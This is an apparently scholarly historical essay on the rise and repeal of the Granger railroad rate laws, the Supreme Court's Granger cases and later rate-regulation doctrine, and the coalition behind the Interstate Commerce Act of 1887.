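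Mitchell's company and the Chicago & North Western refused to comply and went to court. They made the same contract argument as the Illinois railroads, since their charters from the 1850s had not limited their rates, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*. A circuit court ruled for the state in July 1874, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court, under its new chief justice, Edward Ryan, also ruled against the companies that year. Lyon summarized the ruling in *Ackley v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co*, a later case about lumber charges, writing that the legislature had authority under the constitution to limit what railroads charged for carrying people and property in the state. North Western bondholders from outside Wisconsin also sued to stop the company from obeying the law, in a case that went to the US Supreme Court.

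After losing in the state court, the railroads changed their Wisconsin rate schedules to comply with the law. The Iowa companies had been following events in Wisconsin. Throne reports that the July decision left railroad men in Chicago without a common plan, and that their threats to close some stations lost their force.

Some Iowa railroads found that they could obey the rate law and still make it unpopular by raising interstate rates. Iowa could limit only the price of trips within its borders, and most of its surplus grain left the state. Hugh Riddle, vice-president of the Rock Island, wrote to Governor Carpenter that his company would follow the state's schedule as an experiment and adjust its interstate rates to keep the revenue it was entitled to. Companies that ignored the schedule also raised their interstate rates. In Fort Dodge, the increase was 5½ cents a bushel on wheat, and the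 local editor complained that Iowans were losing more on interstate shipments than they saved on local ones.

The railroads also withdrew favors. Lumber dealers in Clinton, on the Mississippi, had long had special rates to points inside Iowa. The law banned special rates, so the railroads charged the dealers more, lumber shipments fell, and within a month the dealers were asking for repeal. Reports from Clinton also said that the North Western had cut its shop workers to five days a week. A newspaper in nearby Muscatine suspected a scare meant to stop enforcement of the law.

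Fred O'Donnell, a former legislator, told a committee in 1876 that the railroads had raised interstate rates "to create opposition to the law", not because they needed the money. Iowa railroads earned $1 million more in 1874 than in 1873, which seems to support him, though the higher interstate rates may themselves have caused the increase. The stronger evidence is that the Burlington and the Illinois Central, the two companies that refused to comply, did worse than those that obeyed.

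Miller found that the Burlington consulted the other large Iowa railroads before refusing to comply, because it would have lost traffic if the Rock Island had cut rates while it did not. It distrusted local judges and juries, so it asked a federal court to stop Iowa's attorney general from suing, but the court ruled against it in May 1875. In private its managers were less defiant. Robert Harris, the general superintendent, had written in 1873 that "wild, unreasonable and unnecessary cuttings and discriminations" had caused the outcry.

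### The warning that capital would leave

Mitchell also told the governor that the Potter Law had ended any prospect of new railroad building in Wisconsin. In 1885 Arthur Hadley, an economist who later became president of Yale, wrote what became the standard version of this claim. He said that construction had stopped, that no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend in the law's second year, and that the men who passed the law had rushed to repeal it. Detrick shows that other writers repeated this account for years, sometimes almost word for word.

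Detrick's figures don't support it. Wisconsin's track grew 8.7 percent in 1874 and 1875, faster than track in any of the seven nearby states he compared it with. He put more emphasis on a 36.6 percent increase from 1873 to 1875, but most of that came in 1873, before the law existed. Railroads paid no dividends in eighteen states in 1874, and in the same number of states in 1875. Miller adds that the stocks and bonds of the Burlington's Iowa line held fairly steady through 1874, so its investors don't seem to have panicked.

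The warning that rate laws would discourage construction still persuaded people who had no railroad. After the Panic of 1873, construction fell nationwide from about 5,800 miles a year to 2,300, and a town waiting for its first line could easily blame the rate law. In February 1878 residents of Linn County, Iowa, asked the North Western for an extension. Its general manager, Marvin Hughitt, replied that his stockholders "would not invest a dollar" in fixed railroad property in Iowa under the existing laws. Yet Governor Carpenter had told the legislature in January 1874, two months before the law passed, that construction had already fallen sharply. Governor Joshua Newbold pointed out in 1878 that Iowa's mileage had since grown faster than mileage in the surrounding states.

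### Three retreats

Minnesota was the first of the three states to undo its rate law. Kanazawa and Noll describe its politics as so closely balanced that each legislature undid or limited the work of the one before. The 1875 act abolished the board and its power over rates, and replaced them with a general ban on discrimination and unreasonable prices, which shippers had to enforce themselves by suing for triple damages. A farmer with one carload of wheat again had to prove in court what a fair rate was. A single commissioner could examine the railroads' books and report to the governor.

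In Wisconsin the reform coalition lost the election of 1875. The next legislature repealed the Potter Law, including its rate schedule, and replaced it with a weaker law that had one commissioner instead of three. Even so, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society, people considered the legislature's right to regulate rates settled.

Iowa kept its rate law longer, partly because the railroads demanded too much. In 1876 E. H. Thayer, a newspaper editor in the legislature, proposed a commissioner who could raise the scheduled rates by up to 20 percent or lower them by up to 15. Some railroads would have accepted this, but others insisted on full repeal, and the bill failed 59 to 36. The legislature did offer to waive the penalties railroads already owed if they promised to obey the law for two years and not to make up the difference by charging more for interstate freight. The Burlington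 and the Illinois Central accepted.

The railroads prepared better for the next session. In the summer of 1877 John Duncombe, a lawyer for the Illinois Central, hired a veteran politician named Charles Aldrich to tour northern Iowa, where railroads were scarce, and find out who was likely to reach the legislature and which friendly candidates needed help. Aldrich then went east and persuaded a reporter at the New York Tribune to start the public campaign with an editorial. It ran on November 15, after the election. Throne found that the railroad question had hardly come up before the vote, and the Republican platform didn't contain the word "railroad".

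Repeal passed the Iowa House 55 to 43 and the Senate 29 to 21, and Governor John Gear signed it on March 23, 1878, four years to the day after Carpenter signed the original rate law. The new law replaced the rate schedule with a board of three commissioners, which had little power and was funded by a tax on the railroads. Gear did appoint capable people, starting with Carpenter.

William Larrabee's career shows how Iowa returned to stronger regulation. As a state senator he voted against the 1874 law because he thought it would have little effect and might make things worse, according to the Iowa History Journal's *Larrabee's battle against the railroads*. He supported the commission in 1878. But the railroads kept pooling and charging discriminatory rates, and he later concluded that either the law had given the commissioners too little authority or they had failed to use it. The railroads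 blocked every attempt to strengthen the law until the legislature succeeded in 1888, when Larrabee was governor. By then, few Iowans had a direct financial stake in opposing regulation. In the mid-1880s, only 740 of the 25,900 stockholders in Iowa railroads lived in the state.

### Did the decline of the Grange cause repeal?

Kanazawa and Noll think the rise and fall of these laws matched that of the Grange quite closely. They reprint figures on the number of local lodges, not members, per 100,000 farm people, taken from Solon Buck's 1913 history of the movement.

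| State | May 1873 | Mar. 1874 | Sept. 1874 | Jan. 1875 | Oct. 1875 | July 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 631 | 775 | 806 | 735 | 452 | 382 |
| Minnesota | 238 | 478 | 540 | 490 | 441 | 271 |
| Wisconsin | 82 | 235 | 289 | 284 | 251 | 162 |
| Illinois | 109 | 284 | 376 | 377 | 194 | 157 |

At its peak, the Grange in Iowa had one lodge for every 124 farm people. Less than two years later, it had lost more than half of its lodges.

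Repeal followed the Grange's decline less closely than Kanazawa and Noll suggest. Minnesota abandoned its law in 1875, when the January count of Grange lodges was only 9 percent below the peak. Wisconsin repealed its law in March 1876, after losing about an eighth of its lodges by the previous October. Iowa had lost 44 percent by October 1875, but its legislature refused to repeal the law the next spring. Illinois lost the largest share, 58 percent from September 1874 to July 1876, and kept its law. A weaker Grange may have made repeal easier, but it can't explain which states repealed their laws or when.

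Throne offers a shared cause, which is that Americans accept public control of business in hard times and give it up when prosperity returns. This fits the passage of the laws better than their repeal, because Detrick dates the end of the depression to 1879, after all three states had already retreated. The depression probably hurt the laws more directly, by stopping construction and making the railroads' warning believable. That would also explain why only 10 of the 36 Iowa legislators from the western part of the state, where railroads were few, voted to keep the law, compared with 33 of the 68 from the east.

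### Farmers or merchants?

Buck's *The Agrarian Crusade* treats the Granger movement as the first stage of a long farmers' campaign. According to Crosson's review of Miller's *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971), Buck's 1913 history held that the movements for farmers and for railroad regulation began separately but joined in a single crusade. Miller wrote his book in answer to Buck. He calls the laws "in no sense agrarian" and says the larger part was played by merchants in towns that discriminatory rates had put at a disadvantage.

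His case is strongest in Iowa. Suppose wheat sells for the same price in Chicago and in Burlington, on the Mississippi, but shipping a bushel from an inland station costs 20 cents to Chicago and 22 cents to Burlington, which is less than half as far. The Burlington merchant must offer the farmer two cents less than his Chicago rival does or take the loss himself. The farmer can sell to Chicago instead. So the merchant most needed local rates brought down to the long-haul level, as Iowa's schedule did.

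The State Grange had asked for maximum rates in January 1873, but a year later it instead proposed an appointed commission that would study the problem first. John Scott, who led its delegation, said the legislators had taken up the question as innocently as an infant playing with a serpent. Railroad lobbyists and the Grange ended up supporting the same milder bill. Boden (1971), in a review also titled *Railroads and the Granger Laws*, takes this agreement as a sign that the railroads' real opponents were the commercial interests of cities with unfavorable rates. When the rate law came under attack, merchants in Dubuque and Davenport lobbied hardest to save it. In the 1878 legislature, 43 percent of the farmers voted against repeal, the same share as in the legislature as a whole.

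Merchants alone can't explain why the law passed in 1874. Crosson points out that the river towns had been asking for such a law since 1860, and that Miller never adequately explains why rural districts finally voted with them. The farmers Buck describes are the most likely reason. About 70 members of the 1874 legislature were Grangers, and only 13 members of both houses voted no, so most of the Grangers must have voted for the bill, though their order's leaders opposed it. *The Passage and Repeal of Iowa's Granger Law, 1868-1878* (Bailey, 1974) credits the law's speedy passage to the Anti-Monopoly party, which Democrats built in 1873 to turn resentment of outside corporations into votes. *Anti-Monopoly Party in Iowa* shows that the party also had rural roots, as individual Grangers and other farmers had sponsored the first independent political meeting in Des Moines that May. Angry farmers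 supplied the votes for a law whose contents the merchants' complaint seems to have shaped.

Neither account has been tested as thoroughly in the other two states. Miller's main evidence for Minnesota is a dispute between grain merchants in Rochester and the Winona & St. Peter Railroad, which Crosson finds too narrow to explain a state law. Crosson calls the origin of Wisconsin's Potter Law an enigma. Atkinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and Railroad Regulation*, studies the West Wisconsin Railroad and finds that farmers, merchants, townspeople, passengers and lawyers all demanded public control of the railroads. With so many groups in favor, it is hard to say which of them was mainly responsible for the law.

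## The Granger cases of 1877 and later court limits on rate laws

On March 1, 1877, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Illinois elevator law and the railroad laws of Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin in rulings known as the Granger cases. The rulings came too late to save the rate laws of Minnesota and Wisconsin, and Iowa repealed its own a year later. But they established that a state could limit what a private company charged. For the next 57 years, lawyers argued over which companies the rule covered and how low a state could set their prices.

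### Munn v. Illinois

The leading case was about grain elevators, although regulating railroads was easier to justify because they held state charters and used the state's power to take land. Munn & Scott had built the Northwestern Elevator in 1862 with its own money on leased ground, and the firm had no special privilege from the state. If Illinois could cap this firm's prices, it could probably cap a railroad's.

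Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for seven of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices, took his description of the trade from the firm's brief. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's elevators on its way to four or five states on the coast. Each elevator held 300,000 to a million bushels. In 1874 Chicago had fourteen elevators with about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all and agreed on prices every year. Waite concluded that this might amount to a "virtual" monopoly.

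The cap mattered most for grain that stayed in storage. According to Justice Stephen Field, who dissented, the law added ten days to the first storage period and lengthened each later one from ten days to fifteen for the same half cent. The price of sixty days' storage would have fallen from four cents a bushel to three.

The firm based its main argument on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The firm still owned its elevator, but it argued that the state had taken part of the elevator's value.

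The Constitution does not define "deprive", so Waite looked at how governments had regulated prices in the past. England and the American colonies had long set maximum prices for ferries, bakers, millers, innkeepers and common carriers. In 1820 Congress let the city of Washington set charges at private wharves and fees for sweeping chimneys, even though the Fifth Amendment already bound Congress to the same due process rule. Waite reasoned that limiting a price did not by itself deprive the owner of property.

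He still needed a way to tell which prices a state could limit, and he found it in a treatise on ports by Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. Hale wrote that a man could build a wharf for his own profit and charge whatever his customers would pay. But if everyone who came to the port had to use a public wharf, because the king had licensed no other or no other existed, its charges had to be reasonable. Hale called such a wharf "affected with a public interest". In 1810 an English court had applied this rule to the London Dock Company, which owned the only warehouses where importers could store wine before paying duty.

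Chicago's elevators fit this reasoning quite well, since farmers and merchants had to use them and the owners agreed on the price. But Waite also stated the rule much more broadly, writing that property took on a public interest when its use made it "of public consequence" and affected "the community at large". A town's bakeries affect the community at large even when a dozen of them compete. Waite never said whether his rule required a monopoly, and that omission caused much of the later trouble.

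He also held that the owners had always been subject to the state's power to regulate, even though they had built the elevator before the law existed. He added that they could escape regulation by leaving the business, but that option was of little use to people who had already invested their capital in a grain elevator.

The firm also argued that courts, if anyone, should decide what price was reasonable. Waite replied that legislatures had always set these limits, and that if any facts could justify a law, judges must presume those facts existed. He admitted that legislatures might abuse the power, but wrote that for protection "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

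He treated interstate commerce less carefully. To show how much the public depended on the elevators, he accepted that the grain passing through them made up the largest part of the western states' interstate trade. He then called their regulation "a thing of domestic concern" because the buildings stood in Illinois. He held that Illinois could regulate them until Congress acted, even if the effects reached other states.

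### Field's dissent

Field thought the ruling left private property with no real protection. Illinois had declared the elevators public warehouses, but he wrote that a state could not turn a tailor's shop into a public one by calling it public. In his view, the elevators were private buildings, and the public had the same interest in them as in any other useful business.

He mainly objected that Waite's test had no limit. The public has a greater interest in housing than in grain storage, he argued, so a legislature could set every rent without considering what the house had cost to build. By the same reasoning, it could also set the price of cloth, machinery, books, newspapers and everything else, "from a calico gown to a city mansion".

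Field also rejected the idea that owners lose nothing as long as they keep their title. He argued that property is valuable because of its use and the income from it, so an owner whose income does not cover expenses is no better off than one whose property the state has seized. He accepted that a state could require thick walls, ban explosives or close a business that poisoned the air, because those rules protect other people. But he argued that the price an owner charged had no bearing on that kind of harm.

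Field offered a narrower test. A state could regulate prices where the government had given the owner some privilege, such as the right to run a ferry or to wait for passengers at a stand on a public street. Parliament had given the London Dock Company its monopoly, but no government had given Munn & Scott any such privilege.

The old authorities don't settle whether Waite or Field was right. Hale wrote of a port where "there is no other wharf", which supports Waite's point about a monopoly in fact. But in the same sentence he called it a public wharf, which Field took to mean one that the king had licensed or the owner had dedicated to public use. The judge in the dock case likewise mentioned both the company's legal privilege and its "virtual monopoly".

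Field was right that Waite's broad statement could cover almost any business, but Field's own test would have left shippers with no protection from nine firms that agreed on prices without help from the state. His test would still have let states regulate railroad rates, because the railroads held the kind of privilege he had in mind. In 1888 Field wrote for the Court that a legislature could set those rates if no contract prevented it.

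### Charters and traffic across state lines

The main issue in the railroad cases was the contract argument that had troubled Illinois. In *Chicago, Burlington, and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa*, Waite agreed that a charter was a contract. But the Iowa company's charter, granted under the state's general corporation law, left the company subject to any rules the legislature might later enact. Waite wrote that if investors had wanted a guaranteed rate, they could have asked for one before building, and declined to invest if the state refused.

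The Burlington pointed out that Iowa had left rates alone for more than twenty years and lenders had relied on this. The company had leased the Iowa line and taken on more than $7 million of its debts, expecting to pay them from its earnings. Waite answered that a government does not lose a power by leaving it unused. Parliament, he noted, had regulated carriers' charges from 1691 to 1827 and could do so again. He added that the lease and the mortgages did not limit the state's power, because the original company could not pledge rights it did not have.

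Wisconsin's case was simpler, because its constitution let the legislature alter or repeal any corporate charter. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Peik v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* that this power covered rates, even for a company that had merged with Illinois railroads. The Court also let Wisconsin regulate freight shipped into or out of the state until Congress passed its own law. But in *Wabash* (1886), the Court held that only Congress could regulate such interstate traffic.

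Two other U.S. Supreme Court rulings made rate caps harder to avoid. In *Chicago, Milwaukee and St Paul Railroad Company v. Ackley*, the Court held that a railroad could not collect more than Wisconsin's maximum by proving that its charge was reasonable. In a Minnesota case, it held that the state constitution's duty to carry freight on "equal and reasonable terms" did not limit the legislature's power over rates.

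One weakness in Waite's advice about the polls was that Peik and his fellow plaintiffs could not vote for the legislators who had set the railroad's rates. They held the railroad's bonds but lived outside Wisconsin. Voters in the state could therefore cut the rates and leave much of the cost to investors elsewhere. Waite's view has some support, since an election led Wisconsin's legislature to weaken the law before the Court ruled, but the bondholders had no vote in that election.

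Field's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Stone v. Wisconsin* covered all the railroad cases. He wrote that the Court had missed a chance to protect investors from "practical confiscation" and the public from extortionate charges. Over the next two decades, the Court tried to protect both groups.

### How judges took back the question of price

The first limit appeared in *Stone v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1886), a case that the railroad lost. Mississippi had created a railroad commission, and the Mobile & Ohio's lender sued to stop it from setting the company's rates. The company's charter said that it could "fix, regulate, and receive" its own charges, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording did not remove the state's power over rates. A state gave up that power only if it said so plainly, and any reasonable doubt counted in the state's favor.

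Near the end of the opinion, Waite wrote, "This power to regulate is not a power to destroy." A state could not make a railroad carry people or goods without reward, or use rate-setting to take its property without just compensation. He did not explain where regulation ended and confiscation began, because the commission had not yet set any rates. But someone had to enforce this limit, and voters could hardly be trusted to enforce it against themselves.

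Four years later the Court gave that job to judges, in a dispute over half a cent a gallon for carrying milk. The Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul charged three cents a gallon from Owatonna and Faribault to St. Paul and Minneapolis. In 1887 Minnesota's new railroad commission ordered it to charge no more than two and a half cents, the rate it charged from some other towns on the line. The company asked to present evidence that three cents was reasonable, but Minnesota's supreme court refused because it read the law as making the commission's decision final. The state's lawyers pointed out that the company had never said the lower price would keep it from paying its debts, according to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway v. Minnesota* (1890).

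The justices ruled for the railroad, holding that taking away its power to charge reasonable rates without a court investigation deprived it of property without due process. Justice Joseph Bradley, who had joined the majority in *Munn*, protested that the ruling practically overruled that case. He called reasonableness "pre-eminently a legislative" question because it involved policy as well as payment (quoted in Gordon, 1986, *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co. v. Minnesota*). His objection is hard to answer on *Munn*'s own terms, because if a legislature could set a final price, it is not obvious why it could not give the same task to a commission with time to study it.

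The Court soon had to decide whether *Munn* was still law. In 1888, New York capped the price of transferring grain through an elevator at five-eighths of a cent a bushel in its three largest cities. J. Talman Budd, who managed an elevator in Buffalo, charged one cent a bushel to unload 51,000 bushels from the ship Oceanica. He collected $510 instead of the legal $318.75, and a court fined him $250.

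By 1892, state courts had used *Munn* to uphold caps on telephone prices in Indiana, regulation of tobacco warehouses in Kentucky, and even a ban on moving unginned cotton at night in Alabama. That year, in *Budd v. New York*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices reaffirmed *Munn* and upheld New York's cap on elevator charges. The majority said the milk case applied only to rates set by a commission, whereas New York's legislature had set this price itself. Oddly, this gave a commission that had examined one charge on one railroad line less deference than a legislature that set a single price for every elevator in three cities.

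In *Budd*, the Court also stretched the idea of monopoly. Buffalo had thirty or forty grain elevators, and some in New York harbor were boats that moved from ship to ship. The owners insisted that they competed. The Court accepted that elevating grain was "an actual monopoly", but it also relied on the volume of grain and its importance to the state's trade.

Justice David Brewer, writing for three dissenters, stated Field's argument more clearly. He distinguished public use of property from public interest in how it is used. A railroad, he reasoned, is a highway, which the state could build itself, so a company that builds one is doing the state's work. By contrast, everyone in a village cares about the goods, prices and opening hours of its only store, but that doesn't give the villagers a right to control them. Brewer also distinguished monopolies created by law from monopolies of fact,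 which he thought anyone with enough money could break by building another elevator. But money might not have been enough in Chicago before 1870, when the railroads' exclusive contracts could leave a new elevator without grain.

In 1894, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out rates in *Reagan v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* because they were so low that they virtually took property, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fair Return on Fair Value*. The Court soon ended the special treatment for legislatures by holding that judges could also review rates a legislature set directly.

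### Fair return on fair value

In 1893 Nebraska passed a law that cut local freight rates by an average of 29.5 percent. The railroads' investors sued, and in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) a unanimous Court struck the rates down. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints much of Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion, including his calculations for the Burlington railroad. In the year to June 1891, the company spent $66.24 for every $100 it earned in the state. A witness who worked for the state's transportation board estimated that local freight cost at least $10 more per $100 earned, or $76.24. Under the new law the company would have collected only $70.50 for the same work, and so lost $5.74.

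Without those extra ten points, the Burlington would have made $4.26 instead of losing money. The calculation also assumed that lower rates would bring in no new traffic. Even on these assumptions, the Union Pacific would have made a small profit in two of the three years the Court examined.

Nebraska argued that the Court should count the companies' interstate profits too. Harlan refused, holding that local rates had to cover the cost of local business. This protected railroads from a state that wanted shippers elsewhere to pay for its low rates. But the ruling also required judges to divide the cost of track between the local and interstate trains that shared it, and there is no single correct way to do that.

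The railroads wanted rates high enough to pay interest on all their debts and a dividend on all their stock. Harlan rejected that as well, because it ignored the public's right to a reasonable price. He held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it used to serve the public. In simple form, the rule allows revenue of

R = C + rV

where C is the yearly cost of running the business, V is the fair value of its property and r is a fair rate of return. Harlan listed several things to consider in finding V: what the property had cost to build and improve, what it would cost to build now, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, its probable earnings under the rates in question, and its operating expenses. He did not say how much weight each should get.

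Two of these make the rule circular. Suppose a railroad carries 10,000 carloads a year at a running cost of $140,000, and investors will buy the company at whatever price gives them a 6 percent return. If the court treats that price as the fair value and allows a 6 percent return on it, the results are as follows.

| Rate per carload | Revenue | Profit | Market value | Fair return at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
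| $26 | $260,000 | $120,000 | $2,000,000 | $120,000 |
| $20 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| $15 | $150,000 | $10,000 | $166,667 | $10,000 |

Every rate, fair or ruinous, passes the test because the test measures the property by the income that the rate produces. When the state cuts the rate, profits fall, investors pay less for the company, and the smaller profit equals 6 percent of the new value. *Valuation, depreciation and the rate base*, a handbook for rate-setters, makes the same objection, that value is "a result and not a basis of earnings".

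The outcome is no better if the court allows a higher return than investors require, because the justified rate keeps rising. If the company is worth $1 million when it charges $20 a carload, a 7 percent return would justify a profit of $70,000 and a rate of $21. Investors would then value the company at about $1.17 million, and a 7 percent return on that value would justify a rate of about $22.17.

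A court can avoid this circularity by valuing the railroad with a figure that does not depend on the rate, but it has to choose which figure to use. Suppose the railroad in this example cost $1 million to build. A 6 percent return on that sum requires a rate of $20. If prices have fallen and the line would now cost $700,000 to rebuild, the rate drops to $18.20. If prices have risen and rebuilding would cost $1.6 million, the rate rises to $23.60. In *Smyth*, after years of falling prices, William Jennings Bryan argued on the public's behalf for using the cost of rebuilding. By the 1920s prices had risen, and lawyers for the utilities wanted the same method.

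In *State ex rel. Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1923), Brandeis proposed basing the return on the money a company had prudently invested, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes joined his opinion. That amount is recorded in the company's books and does not change with the rates or the price of steel, though a regulator must still decide which spending was prudent. The majority kept to *Smyth*. Gillman and colleagues note that it remained the constitutional limit on rate regulation until the Court overruled it in 1944.

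### The end of the special category

Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, taught his Harvard students that public utility law came down to two questions: which businesses are public, and how much the law should control them. The Supreme Court had answered the second question, though poorly, in *Smyth*. Macey and Richardson's *The Public Law of Public Utilities* (2025) uses Frankfurter's lecture notes to show how unsettled the first question remained four decades after *Munn*.

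Macey and Richardson find that both sides of the debate over regulation claimed *Munn* as their authority. Judges and reformers who favored regulation took it to mean that legislatures could decide which businesses were affected with a public interest. Opponents read it as covering only businesses that the common law had always regulated or that held some government privilege, which was close to Field's position in dissent. The opponents prevailed in a 1927 case about theater ticket brokers, when the Court held that a legislature's declaration of public interest was not conclusive and that judges could always review it.

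Bradley offered a third reading, between these two. Two years after *Munn*, he described the test as whether a business had become "a practical monopoly, to which the citizen is compelled to resort". This test would cover the Chicago elevators but not competing bakeries. His view has some weight because in 1938 the Stanford professor Charles Fairman told Frankfurter that he had found a manuscript showing that Bradley, not Waite, had outlined the majority opinion. But Bradley's later summary can't prove what the other six justices in the majority thought they were joining.

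During the Depression, New York set a minimum price for milk to protect dairy farmers, and a Rochester grocer named Leo Nebbia sold it for less. The milk trade was competitive and nobody considered a grocer a public utility, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and that the phrase meant only that an industry, for adequate reason, was "subject to control for the public good". A price law now satisfied due process if it was reasonably related to a proper purpose and was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory.

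Since 1934, a legislature capping the prices of any business, including an AI firm, has not first had to prove that the business belongs to a special class. Field had warned in 1877 that *Munn* would lead to this, and he was largely right about the law. Macey and Richardson describe the change as a victory for the view that elected legislatures should decide which parts of the economy the state manages. They also build on the historian William Novak, who argues that the modern regulatory state grew out of a widening idea of which corporate services were public. On that account, the phrase "affected with a public interest" mattered less as a fixed test than as a way for states to extend regulation to new industries while courts still demanded a justification.

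Macey and Richardson point out that public utilities still have a special right to challenge regulation under the due process clause, based on a distinction between public and private business that courts have otherwise abandoned. A utility can argue that its allowed return is too low, while an ordinary company that objects to a price cap must usually show that the law is irrational.

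## The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the coalition that passed it

In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate railroad rates on freight that crossed their borders. The House and the Senate had each passed a railroad bill before the ruling, so it was not the sole cause of the federal law that followed less than four months later. That law combined the two bills.

### Two carloads to New York

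The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* concerned two carloads of freight, each weighing 26,000 pounds. The railroad charged one firm $39 (15 cents per hundred pounds) to carry a carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York City. On the same day, it agreed to carry the other for $65 (25 cents per hundred pounds) from Gilman, Illinois, which was on the same line but 86 miles closer to New York. The Peoria car traveled 109 miles inside Illinois, and the Gilman car traveled 23.

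Illinois sued under its 1873 act, which treated a higher charge for a shorter haul as evidence of unjust discrimination. The railroad replied that neither price was for a trip within Illinois, since each covered the whole journey to New York. The Illinois Supreme Court got around this by assuming that each price was spread evenly over the route. Suppose Gilman was 900 miles from New York. The Gilman shipper then paid $1.66 for the 23 miles to the state line, and the Peoria shipper paid 91 cents for those same 23 miles. (The Peoria car's full 109 miles in Illinois came to $4.31, so the state's case depended on comparing the stretch that both cars used.)

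The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroad, six to three. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that a trip from Peoria to New York was a single voyage, and that all of it was interstate commerce, including the miles in Illinois. The state could regulate a shipment from Cairo to Chicago, but not the Illinois part of a shipment to New York. His main reason was that the burden on trade would be intolerable if every state along the route made its own rules. For example, a railroad might be willing to carry a New Yorker's goods to Peoria for 15 cents, but the Illinois law would forbid it because the company had charged someone else 25 cents to Gilman. Miller assumed that the railroad would obey by raising the Peoria rate, though it could also have cut the Gilman rate.

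Under this doctrine, now called the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. It has also become an issue for state AI laws.

The ruling was hard to reconcile with the Granger cases of 1877, in which the Court had let Wisconsin regulate interstate freight until Congress acted. Miller, who had joined those opinions, admitted that their language could support Illinois and accepted his share of the responsibility. He said the justices had hardly considered the point because they were occupied with the larger question of whether a state could limit rates at all. Chief Justice Waite, who had written the 1877 opinions, dissented along with Justices Bradley and Horace Gray.

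Bradley argued in dissent that the railroad owed its existence, its track and its right to charge anything to state law, so the state could regulate those charges within its borders until Congress decided otherwise. He had a strong point about the consequences, because Congress had passed no law on these rates and the decision left the Gilman shipper with no public regulator.

### From the Grange to the oil refiners

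Congress had been debating railroad rates for years. In 1874, near the height of the Grange, the House passed a bill by George McCrary, an Iowa Republican, that would have let nine federal commissioners draw up a schedule of maximum rates. The vote was 121 to 116, according to Haney's *A Congressional History of Railways in the United States* (1910). Opponents warned that railroads would corrupt the commissioners, and that Congress could not hand over its power to set rates, just as it could not hand over its power to set tariffs. The bill never reached the Senate floor, although Republicans held 54 seats there.

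The next campaign began in Pittsburgh. James Hopkins, a local Democrat, told the House in 1876 that the city had once had sixty oil refineries and now had scarcely a third as many. He blamed railroads that had combined with favored refiners. Haney quotes from one such contract, in which a railroad promised to raise or lower its rates as needed to protect its partner from competition. A House committee tried to investigate, but an Iowa congressman complained that in nearly two months only one witness had appeared and nobody had produced a document. Meanwhile, a railroad director accused of belonging to the combination was sitting with the committee.

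Independent refiners threatened by John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil wanted a ban on rebates, the secret refunds that railroads gave to large customers. A lawyer for the refiners revised Hopkins's bill, and John Reagan, a Texas Democrat and former Confederate postmaster general, reworked it in 1878. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* reports that nearly 15,000 people in Pennsylvania signed petitions against rebates and discrimination that year.

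Reagan's bill banned rebates, pooling and higher charges for shorter hauls, and required railroads to post their rates. Shippers would enforce it in court. The minimum penalty was $1,000, and half of it went to whoever reported the offense. Reagan said he did not want to set rates. He thought a few simple rules would remove most complaints.

The short-haul rule was the bill's most disputed provision. Hopkins had cited a report that certain goods cost $6.00 to ship from New York to San Francisco but $8.29 to Winnemucca, Nevada, about 400 miles closer to New York. Opponents answered that ships competed for the San Francisco traffic, and that railroads would lose such business if they had to give every inland town rates as low. The House passed the bill 139 to 104 in December 1878, but the Senate took no action.

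Senator Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, wanted a commission that could judge each case. It could allow harmless low rates, such as those Chief Justice Lawrence had defended in Illinois, while a flat ban would prohibit them along with the unfair ones. But the commission's decisions would depend on the quality of its members, and the railroads would need to win over only a few people.

The two chambers disagreed over railroad regulation in early 1885. Poole and Rosenthal's *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (1994) shows that the House twice rejected a commission, by 125 to 97 and 131 to 93, and voted 125 to 88 to let state courts hear cases. State jurisdiction mattered to farmers, who had lost their local juries when such suits moved to federal court. The House then passed Reagan's bill 161 to 75. The Senate replaced it with Cullom's, 43 to 12, and neither became law.

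A dispute over racial discrimination nearly defeated Reagan's bill before it got that far. In December 1884 Republicans proposed an amendment against racial discrimination on the railroads, and the House adopted it, 134 to 97. Poole and Rosenthal treat the amendment as an attempt to split the bill's supporters, many of whom were Southern Democrats. The next day the House voted 132 to 124 for "separate but equal" wording and then rejected a new ban on racial discrimination, 121 to 114. The 1887 act banned unfair treatment of "any particular person" but did not mention race.

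After the deadlock, Cullom led a committee of five senators that investigated the railroads and reported in January 1886. Haney thinks its report probably did more than any other document to shape the act. He also describes a flood of petitions from citizens and boards of trade asking for a federal law. But merchants weren't united. In 1884 Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, had complained that the House was forcing "reactionary measures" on the nation's commerce and would paralyze his city's port.

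### What the act required

President Grover Cleveland signed *An act to regulate commerce* on February 4, 1887. It covered railroads that carried people or goods between states or to and from foreign countries. It covered boats only when a railroad and a boat line carried a shipment under a common arrangement. The act left the regulation of traffic within a single state to the states.

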